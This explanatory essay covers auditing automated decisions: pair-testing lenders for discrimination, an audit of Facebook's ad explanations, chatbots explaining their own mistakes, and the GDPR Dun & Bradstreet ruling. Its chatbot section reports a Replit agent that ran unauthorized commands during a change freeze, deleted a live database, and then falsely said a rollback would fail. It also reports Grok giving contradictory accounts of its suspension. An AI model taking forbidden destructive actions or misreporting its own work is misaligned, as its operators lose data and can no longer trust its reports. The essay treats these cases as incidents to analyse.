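Employment may still affect a service's decisions even if an auditor submits 246 pairs and no decision changes. If the true rate were 1.86%, the auditor would have a 1% chance of seeing no change. A rate of one in 1,000 would probably go undetected, since detecting it with the same confidence takes about 4,600 pairs. At that rate, employment could change the outcome for about 100 of a lender's 100,000 applicants. The rates also varied a lot between the 30 networks. For sex and status, the standard deviation was 0.51 percentage points, almost twice the average, so the number in the table would be far too small for some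 networks.

Auditors can get by with fewer pairs if they choose them well. Many of the swaps in the experiment changed nothing, because both clients had the same value. With a yes-or-no feature, at most about half of the swaps change the value, so an auditor who always changes it needs about half as many pairs or fewer. Testing borderline cases also helps. Suppose the lender requires an income of 42 instead of 40 from people with foreign-sounding names. Among applicants with a debt of 10 or less, the difference shows only in pairs with incomes of at least 40 but below 42. An auditor who first finds the threshold by varying the income can then vary the name just above it, and may need only one pair.

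An auditor needs fewer pairs of applications to detect strong discrimination than weak discrimination. Le Merrer and Trédan relate their test to a rule of thumb in American employment law, under which a selection rate below 80% of another group's suggests discrimination. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applications under one name and 48% of the same applications under another, exactly 80% as many. If it never favors the second name, 12% of pairs are incoherent, and testing 37 pairs is enough to find one with 99% confidence. This calculation requires matched applications. Approval rates for real groups can differ because their incomes differ, and then an auditor can't use the rates to calculate how many pairs to test.

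Auditors also face practical obstacles. A service may limit the number of queries or block someone who sends too many. If its answers are partly random, as a language model's often are, the auditor has to submit each application several times. The auditor may not know which facts the service uses. If the lender relies on a postal code that is closely linked to nationality, changing only the applicant's nationality will not reveal this.

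Customers could pool the real decisions they received instead of inventing applications, but they would have to share private information such as their savings. A service could also treat auditors differently from customers, much as Volkswagen's cars ran differently during pollution tests. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *"Explainable AI" doesn't work for online services*, reports that Le Merrer and Trédan therefore want at least some checks done on the provider's premises. They compare this to restaurant inspections, where inspectors go into the kitchen because the dishes alone don't show whether it is clean. An inspector inside the lender would also not need the sample sizes that earlier theorems require of people who can't query the model.

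### Why am I seeing this ad?

By 2018, ads on Facebook had a button labeled "Why am I seeing this?" Le Merrer and Trédan cite an audit by Andreou and colleagues (2018), who found the button's explanations incomplete and sometimes misleading. The auditors bought ads, so they knew exactly whom each ad was meant to reach. They ran 135 campaigns, 96 of which reached at least one of the volunteers whose browsers were collecting the explanations.

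In 79 experiments, the auditors targeted ads at people with a combination of two or three characteristics. Every explanation mentioned only one of them. When the characteristics were of the same type, the explanation always mentioned the most common one. For example, when an ad was aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation mentioned only video games. This is true, but the rarer interest would tell users more about why the advertiser chose them.

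When an advertiser used more than one type of characteristic, Facebook's explanation mentioned a demographic one if there was one, and left out behavior. The auditors cite earlier research in which users often considered information about their behavior more sensitive than demographics. The explanations therefore tended to omit what users might most have wanted to know.

Some explanations also contained a reason that didn't exist. In 65 experiments, the auditors chose no location, but every explanation added that the advertiser might want to reach people in a certain place, which was wherever the user was. Because Facebook introduced this with "There may be other reasons", the auditors call it misleading rather than incorrect, and they don't believe Facebook intended to mislead anyone.

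The auditors also ran a check that didn't require buying ads. They compared the ad explanations with a separate page where Facebook showed users what it had inferred about them. Across 24 of their 35 volunteers, they found 205 characteristics that appeared in the explanations but never on the page. Outsiders can make this kind of comparison whenever a service gives two accounts of the same information, but they can't tell from a contradiction alone which account is wrong.

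Facebook had each advertiser's instructions on file, so it didn't have to infer why the advertiser had chosen someone. Its explanations were still incomplete because of how it selected what to show. Even perfect access to the real reasons therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. The audit covered Facebook's system at the time and used campaigns that the auditors designed, so it can't be used to estimate what share of ordinary ads had misleading explanations.

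### Asking a chatbot what went wrong

Chatbot users can ask for an explanation when something goes wrong. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from the software company Replit when the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a freeze on changes. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorized commands and had panicked in response to empty queries. It also falsely told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work".

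Lemkin could check the claim about the rollback by trying it, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data. No outsider can check the claim that the agent panicked, which is the only part of the reply that explains why it acted as it did. People who have destroyed something by accident often blame panic, so a language model could generate this explanation from general knowledge. In response, Replit separated the databases used for development from live ones, which prevents such a deletion whatever its cause.

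In August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) lists the reasons Grok gave users afterward. One was that it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide. Others were technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, and wrong answers that users had flagged. Grok told an AFP reporter that an update in July had loosened its filters. Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory answers. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended."

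Contradictory answers can't all be right, so users could tell that some were wrong without knowing the real cause. Repeating a question in new sessions is one of the easiest tests for an outsider to run. Consistent answers would prove little, though, because a model can give the same false account every time.

Grok's answers are also weak evidence about whether models can accurately report their own reasons. X decided to suspend the account, so nothing in the model's processing could have recorded why. Grok could have obtained the reason only from text about the suspension, and AFP reported that nobody had published an official explanation. The experiments on language models' reports are more informative because they test reports about something inside the model.

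### An experiment instead of an answer

A month before the suspension, Grok had published antisemitic posts, and xAI looked for the cause by changing the system and observing the results. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the problem to a July 7 update that had brought back outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours.

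Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's account of how it narrowed down the cause. The company ran "multiple ablations and experiments" (an ablation removes part of a system to see what changes) and blamed three lines in the instructions. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to give controversial opinions in order to engage users, and to reinforce hate speech already in the conversation.

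The explanation appeared on Grok's own profile, where readers could easily have taken it for Grok explaining itself. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, concluded that it seemed to be an official statement from xAI.

Removing an instruction and running the model again is a much better way to find a cause than asking the model. But xAI published no data, so outsiders can't tell how often Grok produced offensive posts with and without each line, whether removing one line would have been enough, or whether the three had this effect only in combination. Only xAI could run the experiment on the system as it was, so readers of its statement are in much the same position as our applicant.

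Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a chatbot's explanation is an output like any other and deserves no more trust than the answer it explains. One of the paper's examples is the New York lawyers who submitted a legal brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and available in legal databases. Searching one of those databases would have exposed the error.

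Sarkar proposes that chatbots asked for an explanation should display a notice that they cannot explain their own behavior. That claim is too sweeping, since some models have accurately reported preferences that researchers planted in them. A notice that nobody has tested the explanation would be more accurate and give users the same reason to check it.

### Why the stories don't give a rate

These incidents prove that deployed chatbots can give false accounts of themselves, but they don't show how often this happens. People post about a deleted database, and journalists report it, but a chatbot's correct explanation of a small mistake rarely gets reported. Even a low error rate could produce many news reports. A service that answers a million requests for explanations a day and gets 99.9% of them right would still give 1,000 wrong answers daily.

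The true rate could also be much higher than the number of stories suggests, because most people never find out that an explanation was false. Lemkin found out only because the data came back. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a random sample of requests and a way to establish the real cause in each case, and outsiders seldom have either. Any estimate would also apply only to the version of the service they tested.

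### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed how much a company has to explain.

In that case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. But Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already disclosed enough. The woman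 challenged the council's decision in a second court, which asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, states that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. This is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, since a plausible explanation that misdescribes the decision would not meet it. Providing the algorithm isn't enough either, because most people couldn't understand it.

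The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual found by querying the model provides this information, as when our applicant learns that an income of 40 would have led to approval. It may not be enough on its own, because it identifies only some of the facts the decision depended on. A language model's self-explanation would be harder to defend, because the model can generate one even if no one has established what procedure it applied. A lender that relied on such explanations would presumably need other evidence that they were accurate.

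Someone who receives an explanation still has to check whether it is true. An expert appointed by the second Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, the woman's data, the value it had assigned her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. To verify all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after the woman's score, which would have let the expert check the stated rule against many results instead of one.

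Such a list may contain other people's data, and the formula may be a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company with either concern must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. The authority or court can therefore compare the explanation with the formula and with other people's scores, even if the person who asked for the explanation never sees either.
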